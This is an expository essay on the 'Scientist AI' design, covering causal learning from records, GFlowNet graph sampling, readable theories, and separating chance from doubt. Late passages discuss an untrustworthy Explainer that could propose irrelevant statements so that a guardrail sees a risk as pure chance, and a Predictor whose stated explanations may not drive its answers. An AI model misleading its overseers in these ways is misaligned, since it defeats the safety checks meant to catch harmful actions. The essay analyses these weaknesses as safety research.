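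How much doubt the system expresses depends on its prior. In the drug example without the severity data, the theory that the drug is harmful and there is no hidden cause is shorter than a theory with an extra variable. If it is 10 bits shorter, it starts with 1,024 times the weight, and it keeps this advantage however many such records are added, since both theories give the records the same probability. The system would then predict, with almost no doubt, a recovery rate of 58% if everyone took the drug, although the records are consistent with anything from 29% to 79%. Other things being equal, Scientist AI's preference for short theories is therefore a preference for theories without hidden causes. Reversing it would take other evidence, such as descriptions of how doctors choose treatments.

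The preference for short theories can also help identify the direction of causation. The model in which rain wets the grass uses the fractions 1/5, 9/10 and 1/10. The reversed model uses 13/50, 9/13 and 1/37 to produce the same table, so it takes more bits to write down. If the causes in nature follow simple rules, describing them in the wrong direction will often take more bits. However, real probabilities are rarely round numbers, and the difference in length may be small or depend on the language used to write the theories. The prior will therefore probably favour the right direction in some cases, but this is not guaranteed for any particular arrow.

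### Experiments already in the record

Scientist AI could learn from experiments as well as passive observation, because people have recorded experimental results for centuries. Suppose the dataset includes a trial in which a coin toss decided who got the drug. The toss replaces the doctors' judgment, so severity no longer affects treatment, and the recovery rates approach 70% with the drug and 50% without it. The theory without a hidden cause predicts 58% with the drug and 62% without it. On average, each pair of patients, one from each group, provides about 0.087 bits of evidence against that theory. A trial of some 230 patients would therefore cancel the theory's 10-bit advantage, and a trial of 1,000 would make the odds billions to one against it.

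The system doesn't have to run the trial to learn from it. It does need to know that a coin flip decided who got the treatment, because the same numbers would allow another explanation if patients had chosen for themselves. Contextualized records could include this fact. Everyday text also describes many smaller interventions, such as a cook leaving out the salt or an engineer replacing a part. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which a network inferred causal relations from data that contained unlabeled interventions.

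This seems to be the strongest reply to the claim that a system must act in order to learn causes. It works well in medicine, agriculture and engineering, where people experiment a lot. But most published trials would enter the dataset as communication acts, so the system would have to judge whether the researchers reported them honestly and whether failed trials went unpublished. The reply is weakest for actions that nobody has taken or would be allowed to test, which include many of the dangerous actions a guardrail has to assess.

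The formal requirement that the data be informative does not fill this gap. Bengio and colleagues write it as

$$I(D_n; W) \to I(\mathcal{O}; W)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another, $D_n$ is the dataset, $W$ is the causal model and $\mathcal{O}$ is everything that somebody could observe. If nobody ever runs a trial of the drug, its results are not among the things somebody could observe. The requirement can then hold in full while the two theories about the drug remain tied.

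### Tests that people run

People could also run new experiments that the system suggests, as in the 2025 design. In the drug example, the system would only need to report that its two leading theories predict different outcomes when treatment is assigned by coin flip. A hospital could then run that trial, and the result would become part of the next dataset.

In principle, this removes the objection, because the inference doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine carried out the intervention. A practical disadvantage remains. The critic expected Scientist AI to fall behind systems that explore for themselves, which is plausible in fields such as programming, where an agent can run thousands of tests while a person reads the first proposal. The delay caused by human involvement matters much less in a clinical trial, where patients need months to recover regardless of who designed the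 study. The system also can't propose a test between two theories if it has generated only one.

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a system can learn how to experiment from records alone. They compare this to becoming a scientist by reading a textbook about past experiments. In each training example, an expert worked with five variables connected by a new causal graph. The expert changed each variable in turn to see the effect, then chose the change that would raise a target variable the most. They trained an agent only to imitate these actions.

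In all the training examples, the variable D had no influence on E, even indirectly. The agent then had to work with new graphs in which the strongest influence on E came through D. It still experimented correctly, discovered the new link and used it to score close to the best possible. Its choices matched the expert strategy much better than they matched simple rules based on correlations. In a harder version with ten variables, only five of which mattered, the agent also learned to experiment on just the relevant ones, including combinations it had never seen in training.

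The agent could do this only because it could intervene during the test. When it could only observe, it failed to find the links it needed. The result therefore supports the idea that a passively trained system could propose good experiments, but it doesn't show that such a system could do without them. The task was also made easier because the agent had a complete list of the variables and could set any of them exactly.

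Lampinen and colleagues also tested DeepMind's Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. Given a few example experiments with explanations and reasoning, it could apply the strategy to new cases. This is evidence against the view, which they cite, that language models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data". Chinchilla is several generations old, and the systems of 2026 routinely run experiments in code. The ability to experiment is therefore less surprising today, but those systems are a less clean test of passive learning because developers have also trained them by letting them act.

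### Sampling causal graphs

The earliest evidence for the world model in the 2025 design comes from GFlowNets that generate causal graphs. In *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) trained a network to build a graph by starting with no arrows and adding one at a time, never closing a loop. Each graph gets the same kind of score as a theory in the world model. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), a thesis on this line of work, explains that the method suits graphs because a graph divides naturally into separate arrows.

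The researchers checked the weights on networks of five variables. These have 29,281 possible graphs, few enough for a computer to score them all and calculate the exact posterior. Across 20 tests with 100 observations each, the GFlowNet's probabilities for arrows and for longer causal paths agreed closely with the exact ones.

With 20 variables, an exact comparison is impossible because there are too many graphs. Even if we knew the order of the variables, there would be 190 possible arrows and about 10⁵⁷ graphs. The researchers instead compared the samples with the graph that had generated the data, and the GFlowNet did about as well as the best alternatives. With 50 variables, it was still competitive, but its results varied more, partly because the network did not fit its training objective well enough.

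With the scoring rule that Deleu and colleagues used, all graphs in an equivalence class have the same posterior probability, and the GFlowNet sampled several members of the same class. A rival method, BCD Nets, returned only two different graphs in 1,000 samples. So a network can represent uncertainty about the direction of arrows when the posterior contains it, as the reply about keeping both theories requires.

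Because of this doubt, recorded data may reveal little about causes, as a test on real data shows. Researchers had measured the activity of 11 signaling proteins in immune cells, and biologists had proposed a reference graph with 17 arrows between them. A common score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true arrow above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. On 853 cells from one experimental condition, the GFlowNet scored 0.54, and the six other methods scored between 0.48 and 0.55. On average, the GFlowNet's graphs needed about 23 corrections to match the reference, while a graph with no arrows would have needed 17.

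The researchers then added cells in which chemicals had changed the activity of particular proteins. With 5,400 cells from nine conditions, six of them interventions, the GFlowNet's score rose to 0.70. The exact posterior, which others had calculated for the arrows alone, scored 0.82.

These numbers fit the critic's objection well. No method found the causal directions without interventions, and the same approach did much better once they were included. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the second dataset was also larger and the researchers had grouped its measurements into a few levels. The reference graph may also be incomplete. The remaining gap between 0.70 and 0.82 measures what the network lost by approximating, because the exact calculation used the same kind of evidence.

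*Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues, 2023) extended the method so that the network first draws a graph and then the numbers that describe each mechanism. The mechanisms could now be small neural networks, which the earlier scoring rules did not allow. On five variables, the typical error in the probability of an arrow was about 0.02, compared with more than 0.2 for the other methods. On data from 61 genes, the extended method predicted new measurements far better than two Markov chain Monte Carlo methods. But good prediction does not confirm the arrows, since equivalent graphs predict the same measurements equally well.

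Both papers report that the network becomes harder to train as the dataset grows, because the posterior concentrates on a few graphs and a single extra arrow can change a graph's score enormously. On 4,200 protein measurements, the 2023 method gave the graphs it sampled too low a probability. On a sample of 100 measurements, its probabilities were much closer to the correct values. A Scientist AI would learn from a vastly larger dataset than either. Deleu and colleagues suggested remedies in 2022, such as sharpening the target gradually during training, but left them for later work.

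### One network for many datasets

A GFlowNet of this kind has to be trained from scratch for each new dataset. *CauScale* (2026) contrasts such methods with amortized ones, which use a single trained network for any table of data. Researchers generate many random causal models, simulate a dataset from each, and train the network to recover the graph from the data. This resembles the training of the inference machine in the 2025 design.

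By 2026, there were many such systems. Thompson, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Arrow*, trained a transformer that predicts which pairs of variables are directly connected and how to order the variables, and combines the two into a graph without loops. They report that it matches or beats existing methods on simulated and real data, and takes much less computation than its strongest competitors. *FoundCause* also predicts where two variables share a hidden common cause, and *CauScale* is designed for large graphs. These systems are substantially faster and more convenient than the methods of 2022, but accuracy is still a problem. *DCD-PFN* (2026) states that networks that reconstruct a whole graph at once often have poor precision, meaning that too many of their arrows are wrong. It proposes finding instead the small set of variables most relevant to one target.

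Training on more simulations does not overcome the limits of observation. The random causal models act as the prior, and at best the network learns the posterior that follows from it. Suppose that, among the simulated tables that look like the bottom row of the drug example, 10% came from models with a hidden common cause. A perfectly trained network will then assign a 10% chance to a hidden common cause, whatever is true of real hospitals. *CausalArena* (2026), a benchmark for these systems, cautions that a high score may reflect how closely the test data resemble the training simulations, as well as skill at finding causes.

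A Scientist AI could have an advantage here, because its prior for a hospital would come from what it has read about doctors, patients and drugs rather than from a generator of random graphs. None of these systems tests that idea, because they receive columns of numbers and don't use what the columns mean.

### From tables to a model of the world

The graphs in these experiments have between 5 and 61 variables, while a model of medicine or politics would need many thousands. The number of possible arrows grows with the square of the number of variables, and the number of possible graphs grows far faster. But size may be the easier part of the problem, since faster computers and better networks have solved similar problems before.

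The form of the data is a greater difficulty. Deleu and colleagues assumed in 2022 that every case is an independent draw from the same process and that the table contains a value for each variable in each case. The data for a Scientist AI would be a list of separate statements, and a variable such as whether it rains in Montreal on 1 January 2030 can have only one value, so there is no table of repeated measurements for it. The system has to infer that rain in Montreal on other days follows the same mechanism, and that rain in Lima perhaps does not. A causal model in the 2026 design is a program, so a single rule can cover every day and city. This is a sensible way to represent such knowledge, but the experiments on graphs provide no evidence that a network can find such programs.

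Someone also chose the variables in each experiment before learning began. Biologists decided which 11 proteins to measure, and the simulated data came with its variables already defined. Deleu and colleagues' 2022 paper left models with latent variables to future work. A network like *FoundCause* can now detect that an unmeasured variable affects both treatment and recovery. In the drug example, this would be enough to stop a doctor from trusting the 58%. To arrive at the 70% instead, someone would still have to suspect that the missing variable is the severity of the illness and measure it, or run a trial.

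## Can theories be written so that people can read them?

The doctor in the drug example needs to know what the hidden cause is, so a warning that one exists is of limited use. Bengio and colleagues treat it as a core safety requirement that people understand why Scientist AI gives an answer. Both versions of the design therefore build explanations from true-or-false statements in ordinary language, mathematics or code, so anyone who doubts a conclusion can look for the faulty step.

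### Scoring an argument

Suppose the people of a village want to know whether their well is safe. The Explainer, which proposes statements for the Predictor to judge, might offer this argument:

| Statement | Probability, given the statements above it |
|---|---|
| The petrol station's underground tank is leaking | 0.8 |
| Fuel from the tank has reached the groundwater | 0.7 |
| The well water is unsafe to drink | 0.9 |

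The probability that all three statements are true is the product of the three numbers:

$$P(s_1, s_2, s_3) = P(s_1)\,P(s_2 \mid s_1)\,P(s_3 \mid s_1, s_2) = 0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.504$$

This is the probability of the whole story, which differs from the probability that the water is unsafe. If no fuel has reached the groundwater, the water might still be unsafe for some other reason, say with probability 0.05. The probability that the water is unsafe is then 0.504 + 0.44 × 0.05, or about 0.53.

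The probabilities have to be conditional. If we don't know whether the tank leaks, the probability of fuel in the groundwater is only 0.56. Multiplying 0.8, 0.56 and 0.53 would give 0.24, which is too low because it counts the doubt about the leak more than once.

A geologist who knows there is a layer of clay under the petrol station can now correct the argument, which they couldn't do if they saw only the final answer of 0.53. If the clay lowers the second probability from 0.7 to 0.1, the total risk falls to about 0.12.

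In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues also let the Explainer propose a structure for the argument, such as a chain or a graph, which determines how to split the joint probability into factors. Fully specifying the joint distribution over twenty true-or-false statements takes more than a million probabilities, but 39 are enough if each statement depends directly only on the one before it.

The 2025 paper suggests measuring an explanation's internal coherence by the joint probability of its statements. This works for comparing arguments of similar detail, but it penalizes more detailed ones. Ten independent steps with a probability of 0.95 each have a joint probability of 0.60, while a vague statement such as "something is wrong with the well" could score higher and explain almost nothing. The score therefore also has to reward explanations that make the answer more certain, which Bengio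 and colleagues also want.

### One theory in three languages

The choice of language affects how precise a theory is, what it can describe and how easily a computer can score it. The earlier theory about wet grass shows the differences.

| | English | Logic | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| The theory | "Grass is usually wet after a rainy night and usually dry after a dry one." | $\forall d\,(\text{Wet}(d) \leftrightarrow \text{Rain}(d))$ | `wet = random() < (0.9 if rain else 0.1)` |
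| Precision | "Usually" has no fixed value | Exact, but without exceptions | Exact, including the role of chance |
| Coverage | Almost anything people talk about | Whatever its vocabulary can express | Any calculation on available data |
| Scoring | Needs interpretation | Mechanical | Mechanical |

Suppose the grass was wet after 18 of 20 rainy nights. The logical version has a likelihood of zero, because a single exception refutes it. The Python version gives this sequence of nights a probability of about 0.0015. The English version gives the same probability if "usually" means 90% of the time, but about a tenth of that if it means 70%, a large enough difference to reverse the ranking of two closely matched theories.

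Many ordinary sentences leave out a number in this way. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) points out that "birds fly" is almost always true, while "birds lay eggs" is true about half the time. Its system can attach two numbers to each English rule, specifying how often the rule fails in each direction.

Code is also limited, because some things are hard to calculate with a program, such as whether a particular shampoo fits a customer's stated preferences. For a shopping assistant, *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to judge the fit. This extends the method to more subjects, but the likelihood then depends on the judgment of another opaque network.

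A common compromise is to state a theory in English and have a language model translate it into Python for scoring. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) does this because natural language is usually imprecise. But the translation has to settle every ambiguity in the English, and a reader of the English may not notice how.

One program for the rule "numbers around 30" might accept the 11 numbers from 25 to 35, and another the 21 numbers from 20 to 40. If examples are random draws from the accepted numbers, then 30, 31 and 33 are about seven times as probable under the narrow program as under the broad one. If the next examples are 24, 21, 36 and 39, only the broad program still fits. The same sentence describes both programs, so a careful reader has to check the code too.

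### How a sentence gets its meaning

In a conventional statistical model, a variable gets its meaning from examples. For example, researchers label thousands of scans as "tumour" or "no tumour", and the model learns what the label stands for. Scientist AI has a variable for every meaningful sentence, including sentences about intentions that nobody can observe, so it cannot have examples for each one. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, explains that a variable will instead get its meaning from the text that names it.

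LawZero says the reuse of words in many contexts anchors these meanings. Perhaps nobody has ever checked the petrol station's tank, but the word "leaking" also appears in records about pipes, tyres and roofs, some of which include measurements of lost pressure or water damage. A network that builds the meaning of a sentence from its words can apply what it has learned from those records to the tank. If "leaking" meant something unrelated in this one sentence, the network would need extra bits to store the exception.

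The dataset also uses the same string of words in two ways, to name a possible fact and to record that someone asserted it. Bengio and colleagues expect one shared representation to be the most efficient way to handle both.

This works best for words with a stable meaning, and "safe" is a harder case. A water company may call tap water safe if it meets the legal limits, while residents may mean that it won't make anyone ill. Suppose the water has a 30% chance of exceeding a limit and a 5% chance of making someone ill. A Predictor that assigns equal probability to the two readings will give "the water is unsafe" a probability of 17.5%.

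That answer reflects the ambiguity, as the 2026 design requires. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would still react to the more worrying reading. For a person, however, 0.175 is the wrong answer to both questions, and seeing the two readings with their separate probabilities would be more useful.

Using the same variable for old claims and new questions can cause problems when a word changes its meaning. Many nineteenth-century chemists used "atom" to mean something that could not be divided, but physicists now use the word for something that can be split. Contextualized records carry dates, which would help the network detect the change. But the Explainer must still propose the truth of the old claim as a latent statement, and unless the pipeline rewrites the claim in modern terms, the same words will stand for two different ideas.

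Vague words also fit poorly into a system of true-or-false variables. "The river is polluted" has borderline cases in which neither "true" nor "false" seems right. Using a measured threshold instead makes the statement definite, but the people who called the river polluted had no such threshold in mind, so their reports are only indirect evidence for the new statement.

When asked at the talk which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio mentioned that the meanings of latent variables might drift. He said he had arguments against this but could not completely rule it out. He suggested tests that compare how the system uses a statement with how an ordinary language model understands it.

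The 2026 paper adds tests of contradiction and entailment. For example, the probability that the tank is leaking fuel must not exceed the probability that it is leaking. Such tests can catch a word that means different things in different sentences. They are less likely to catch a shift in meaning that affects all the related sentences in the same way. Researchers need independent measurements to detect that kind of shift.

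Bengio and colleagues also argue that isolated changes in meaning are not dangerous, because a disaster would take many errors all pointing in the same direction. This may answer the worry about a hidden plan, but a single misunderstood statement is still enough to make a reader draw the wrong conclusion from an explanation.

### Systems that weigh readable rules

Researchers have built small systems that weight rules written in words. Ellis tested one on the Number Game, in which people see a few numbers from a hidden set and judge which other numbers belong to it. A language model proposes descriptions such as "powers of two", and the system translates each description into Python and weights it by a prior and a likelihood.

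The numbers from 1 to 100 include 7 powers of two and 50 even numbers, so a first example of 16 is about 7 times as probable under "powers of two" as under "even numbers". After the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, the ratio is about 2,600. With 50 to 100 proposals, the system's predictions closely matched the average ratings of eight people, whereas the original model of this game considered more than 5,000 hypotheses.

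The second test used 112 logical concepts about coloured shapes, with data from 1,596 people. The system made 100 proposals for each batch of examples. It accounted for 81% of the variance in people's answers, and its accuracy on the task was within 3% of theirs. A rival method, which searched through formulas in a logic with 28 basic terms, made about a billion proposals and matched people slightly less well.

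Ellis then added two concepts, shapes with the most common colour and shapes with the least common colour. New participants learned both quickly, and so did the system. The rival could learn neither, because its 28 terms could not express them. This is good evidence that English can express ideas that the designers of a formal language may not anticipate.

In these experiments, reading the learned rule could also reveal a mistake that a list of correct answers might hide. For one concept, the correct rule was to choose the largest object if it was blue, but the system, and apparently the participants, had learned to choose the largest of the blue objects. The two rules give the same answer whenever the largest object is blue.

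*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* added experiments. In the game Zendo, a player sees an arrangement of blocks that follows a hidden rule, builds seven more arrangements and learns whether each follows it. The player then judges eight test arrangements, half of which follow the rule, so guessing averages 4 correct answers. After each experiment, a language model revised the rules that fitted the data worst. The system averaged 6.55 correct answers, compared with 5.26 for people and 4.60 for a language model that played the game directly. When the system allowed for exceptions to its rules, its score fell to 5.35, but its pattern of mistakes became much more like people's.

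In the second task, the system had to find out which of eight objects made a machine make a sound. It solved 7 of 20 problems perfectly, the best competing method solved 3, and the language model on its own solved none. With only 20 problems, the difference between 7 and 3 could be partly luck. Language models were good at proposing rules but did not consistently beat random choice at proposing experiments. The system made up for this by using the weighted rules to calculate which proposed experiment would best distinguish between them.

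The 2026 system of Piriyakulkij and colleagues stores each hypothesis as an English description together with a Python program. The prior favours short descriptions, and running the program gives the likelihood. The researchers tested the system on 250 rules that turn one list of numbers into another. It was much better than an earlier method at predicting which rules people find hard, although it had a budget of 5 proposals and the earlier method searched up to 500,000 programs for each new example.

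They also report that language models alone neither solved these problems nor matched people's answers. But they deliberately left out reasoning models, which had done much better in ProteinWorld than models that answered quickly. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the best systems of 2026 need the extra machinery.

Another of their results is more worrying for Scientist AI. People who see 30, 31 and 33 tend to settle on "numbers around 30" and keep this idea even after seeing 24, 21, 36 and 39, which are all multiples of three. If 31 comes near the end, they settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. The system reproduced this effect. Reducing the hypotheses it kept from 70 to 20 imitated people who also had to remember other numbers.

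Sensitivity to the order of examples is a success for a model of human thinking. But an exact posterior does not depend on that order, because it multiplies the same likelihoods in any order. A system that keeps only a few readable theories may discard one too early and fail to propose it again. Scientist AI would have to avoid this error with a far larger set of possible theories.

These tasks also all have hidden rules that are short and easy to state. Other recent systems that write theories as programs, such as the player in *Language and Experience* and the Neural Theorizer, also learn worlds that small programs can describe. Their success shows that readable hypotheses work well when the true rules can be written readably too. Ellis doubts whether his method can scale to complex systems of rules.

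### Does readability cost accuracy?

Bengio and colleagues claim that a system can be much more readable than a single large neural network and still predict at least as well. Their main evidence is that compact scientific theories predict extremely well with the help of simulators. Only the theory has to be readable, so a large neural network can do the calculations.

This precedent is encouraging, but the sample is selected, because textbooks mostly cover subjects in which somebody found a compact theory. Nobody has written a short theory for recognizing a cat in a photograph, though neural networks do this easily. The 2025 paper itself raises this objection, as a question about what happens where people have found no better method than fitting a large model directly to the data.

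One answer is to break a theory into many small mechanisms, each with a few causes. Some mechanisms may contain a complicated formula, and as a last resort one could contain the parameters of a specialized neural network. In a theory about injuries, for example, an opaque network might estimate from an X-ray whether a bone is broken. The statements that falls break bones and that broken bones cause pain would remain readable, and doctors could test the network separately.

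Another answer is the prior, which penalizes a theory full of network parameters for its length, but this penalty matters less as the data grow. Suppose an opaque theory has a million parameters of 16 bits each, and a readable rival takes 10,000 bits in total. If the opaque theory saves half a bit on each observation, it will become more probable than its rival after about 32 million observations. A system trained on a large part of the internet could have more data than that in many fields, so the prior protects readability only where a readable theory predicts almost as well.

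Short theories are not always easy to understand, either. Repeating the line `x = (5*x + 3) % 16` runs through the numbers from 0 to 15 in an order that few readers could predict without working it out. In the Number Game, when Ellis replaced the prior over English descriptions with one over Python programs, the system matched human judgments much less well, even after he tuned the prior to people's answers. A theory that is short in code may therefore not be one that people find natural.

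A theory can be too large to read even if every part of it is readable. A person who spent one minute on each of 100,000 mechanisms would need more than 200 eight-hour days. A more modest, practical aim is to let users ask about any part of an explanation and get more detail when they need it.

### Knowledge that stays outside the statements

Most quick answers would come without a full explanation. Bengio and colleagues compare them to the fast intuition a physicist uses to pour a glass of water, which may be impossible to put into words even though the physicist knows the equations for how water flows. Similarly, the system could state the leading causes of an event while the calculation behind its exact probability remained unreadable. Users could ask for increasingly detailed explanations.

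The 2026 paper acknowledges that a network's internal representations could contain beliefs that the Explainer cannot express. For instance, a combination of forty blood values might predict a disease without matching any concept that doctors have. The system could write the combination as a formula, since statements may be mathematical, but doctors would still not know what it meant.

Bengio accepts that the system might contain knowledge that its answers leave out. He argues that, with enough data and computation, users could still trust its confident answers, and that a guardrail could block an action when the answer is "unknown". This makes hidden knowledge less dangerous for a guardrail, but a scientist who asks the same system for help would miss a discovery.

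A harder case is a network whose explanations are coherent but don't determine its answers. Bengio and colleagues again reply that a disaster would take many coordinated errors, that training would penalize these errors, and that there is no reason training would produce them.

LawZero adds that predictions must be made through a readable causal structure. The 2026 design aims for this but does not guarantee it. The Predictor can answer directly, without any explanation. Even when it averages over the Explainer's statements, it also receives the original question, so it could base its answer on the question and largely ignore the statements.

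### Changing the theory to see what happens

Researchers can test directly whether a system uses its stated theory by changing the theory and checking that the answer changes by the right amount. In the earlier simulation of mornings, the probability of rain given wet grass was 0.69 if something else wets the grass on 10% of dry mornings, and 0.43 if it does so on 30%. They could give the system the first theory, change the 10% to 30%, and see whether its answer moves to 0.43.

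If the system still answers 0.69, its prediction does not depend on its explanation. An answer of 0.60 would suggest that the theory has some influence, but much less than it should. The test also needs changes that should have no effect. Replacing "grass" with "lawn" should leave the answer at 0.69, and the overall probability of rain should stay at 0.20 after either change. Without these checks, a system that reacts to any edit could appear to be using its theory.

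In the system of Piriyakulkij and colleagues, the Python program makes the predictions, so editing the program changes them automatically. Editing the English description beside it isn't guaranteed to change the predictions to match. To test this, someone would have to edit the description, translate it into a program again and check that the new program behaves as the new description suggests. Scientist AI needs this test more, because it uses a neural network to get from the theory to the answer.

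Telling the system to assume something tests only how it responds to the assumption. To learn whether a direct answer depends on an unstated belief, researchers have to change the belief inside the network. Tsvilodub and colleagues did something similar when they copied internal estimates from one flight-booking model into another. In the well example, researchers would find the network's internal estimate of the probability that fuel has reached the groundwater, lower it, and check whether the direct estimate of the risk also falls.

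Researchers can run exact tests only on theories they can simulate or calculate by other means. For a theory about a war or a new technology, they may know only whether a given change should raise or lower the risk. A system could get that direction right and still give its stated reasons far too little or far too much influence.

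## Can doubt about theories be told apart from chance?

Someone who understands every statement in an explanation may still not know whether its final probability reflects chance or a lack of knowledge. If we know that a coin is fair, the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if the coin has either two heads or two tails and we have no idea which. No amount of study will improve the forecast for the fair coin, but after one toss of the other coin, we know how every later toss will land.

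*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% from little data. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains even when we know the right theory. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about which theory is right, and more data could reduce it. Scientist AI also has computational uncertainty, which is the error that remains because the network has not computed enough.

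### Splitting one bit of doubt

The usual way to separate chance from doubt about theories uses entropy. For an event with probability $p$, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5, about 0.47 bits at 0.9, and zero if the outcome is certain.

If we knew which theory was right, the entropy of its prediction would measure the aleatoric uncertainty. Since we don't know, the standard measure takes the entropy under each theory and averages it by posterior weight, as *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains. The remainder is the mutual information between theory and outcome. Leaving out the data and the question to keep the notation short, it is

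$$I(Y;T) = \sum_T P(T) \sum_y P(y \mid T)\,\log_2\frac{P(y \mid T)}{P(y)}$$

The logarithm of the fraction is a difference, so the formula splits into two sums. The sum with $\log_2 P(y \mid T)$ equals minus the average entropy under the theories, written $H(Y \mid T)$. In the other sum, adding up $P(T)\,P(y \mid T)$ over all theories gives $P(y)$, so this sum becomes the entropy of the averaged prediction, $H(Y)$. Rearranging gives

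$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid T) + I(Y;T)$$

For theories A and B from the earlier example, the calculation is as follows.

| | Theory A | Theory B | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior weight | 1/3 | 2/3 | |
| Probability of the event | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.74 |

The averaged prediction of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit. About 0.74 bits of this are aleatoric, and the other 0.26 are epistemic. The fair coin and the coin with two identical sides also have 1 bit of entropy each, but it is all aleatoric for the fair coin and all epistemic for the other.

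Mutual information is symmetric, so we should also expect to learn 0.26 bits about the theories by seeing whether the event happens. Before the observation, the weights of 1/3 and 2/3 have an entropy of 0.92 bits. If the event happens, the entropy rises to 0.97 bits, so we are slightly less sure which theory is right. If it does not happen, the entropy falls to 0.35 bits. These outcomes are equally likely, so the average entropy afterwards is 0.66 bits, which is 0.26 bits lower than before.

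### When the source of doubt matters

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* points out that the source of uncertainty may not matter when someone has to make a single decision immediately. A 5% risk of harm is a 5% risk whether it comes from chance or from a theory that is probably wrong.

Whether the risk comes from chance or from doubt about theories matters more when the same decision is repeated. Suppose an AI agent wants to take an action 20 times. If every theory puts the risk at 5% each time, independently, the probability of at least one harmful result is 64%. If instead one theory with a weight of 5% predicts harm every time and the others predict none, the probability is only 5%, but if that theory is right, all 20 actions do harm. The expected number of harmful results is 1 in both cases. If the operator stops the agent after the first harmful result, the expected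 number falls to 0.64 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

Whether the risk comes from doubt about theories or from chance also matters when the operator can wait. A safe test of the action would help if the theories disagree about its result, but not if they all predict the same risk. Separating doubt from chance could also help people notice a minority theory that predicts harm, which can be easy to miss in an average.

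### Doubt that a calculation would remove

A network might also give a probability of 0.5 to the statement that the trillionth decimal digit of pi is even. The digit does not depend on chance. The exact posterior is either 0 or 1, and a long enough calculation would show which, without any new observation of the world.

Bengio and colleagues relate this computational uncertainty to epistemic uncertainty because training a network on more examples can reduce it, although those examples can come from simulations. They propose estimating it with other researchers' methods for measuring the errors of trained predictors.

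A network's reported probability mixes all three kinds of doubt, and we cannot find the computational part by subtracting the other two. Suppose the network answers 0.6 where the exact average of the predictions of theories A and B is 0.5. The entropy of its answer is 0.97 bits, below the correct 1 bit. Here the computational error makes the network look more certain than it should be, whereas in the example of pi it made the network look less certain.

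The 2026 design allows a more direct approach, because exact calculation would settle any statement about the posterior, such as "the posterior probability is below 0.55". If the Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.8, the doubt must be computational. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the entropy of such answers as a measure of insufficient computation. But the same network estimates both the posterior and the probability of statements about it, so a network that underestimates a risk may also give a high probability to the statement that the risk is below the threshold.

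### Asking the Predictor again

The Predictor returns a single number for each query. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* assigns zero epistemic uncertainty to an agent with only one predictive distribution, since such an agent acts as if it knew that distribution exactly. To separate doubt about theories from chance, someone has to ask the Predictor the same question under different theories.

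The Predictor's queries cannot refer to complete causal models, so the user needs a statement on which the theories disagree. Suppose the event is a pump failure this month, and vibration wears out this type of pump according to theory A but not theory B. Three queries are enough: the probability that this claim is true, the probability of a failure if it is true, and the probability of a failure if it is false. If the answers are 1/3, 0.9 and 0.3, the split is again 0.74 bits from chance and 0.26 bits from doubt about the theories.

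With many statements, the system can use the slower procedure in which the Predictor samples truth values for the Explainer's statements. Each sample $z^{(k)}$ already comes with a probability for the answer, so the aleatoric part is approximately

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H\left(Q(y \mid x, z^{(k)})\right)$$

Subtracting this number from the entropy of the averaged answer gives the epistemic part. Sampling the truth values together also avoids the problem that the separate weights of overlapping theories can add up to more than one. The paper does not describe this use of the samples, but it would take almost no more computation than producing an averaged answer.

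Inconsistent answers can make the result meaningless. In the earlier example of a change to a program, the Predictor directly estimated the risk of a security hole at 0.05. It gave a probability of 0.6 to the statement that the new code passes user input on unchecked, and put the risk at 0.7 if this was true and 0.02 if it was false. The average entropy under the two possibilities is 0.59 bits, but the entropy of the direct answer is only 0.29 bits. Subtracting the first from the second gives an epistemic uncertainty of −0.30 bits, which is impossible. Replacing the direct answer with the weighted average of the two conditional risks, 0.43, gives a sensible value of 0.40 bits. A negative result is therefore a sign that the direct answer contains a large computational error.

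A small number of samples, like a small ensemble, will usually miss a theory with a weight of 1%. If they miss it and all the other theories agree, the estimated epistemic uncertainty will be zero.

### Who decides what counts as chance

Unlike the exact average, the split depends on which statements the Explainer proposes. In the earlier example, the probability that a bridge is closed this morning is 0.69, which has an entropy of 0.89 bits. The table shows the split for three different statements, assuming that workers put up barriers if and only if the bridge is closed.

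| Proposed statement | Averaged answer | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The river flooded last night | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Today's date is an even number | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0 |
| There are barriers across the bridge | 0.69 | 0 | 0.89 |

All three rows are calculated correctly. Adding statements to a list can move uncertainty from the aleatoric column to the epistemic one but never the reverse, because extra information never increases the average remaining entropy. Even the uncertainty about a coin toss becomes mostly epistemic if the list includes the coin's exact speed and spin.

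This is a serious weakness for a design that allows the Explainer to be untrustworthy. An Explainer that proposed only irrelevant statements could make a question look like pure chance even when a simple test would settle it. Training would not correct this, because the averages agree.

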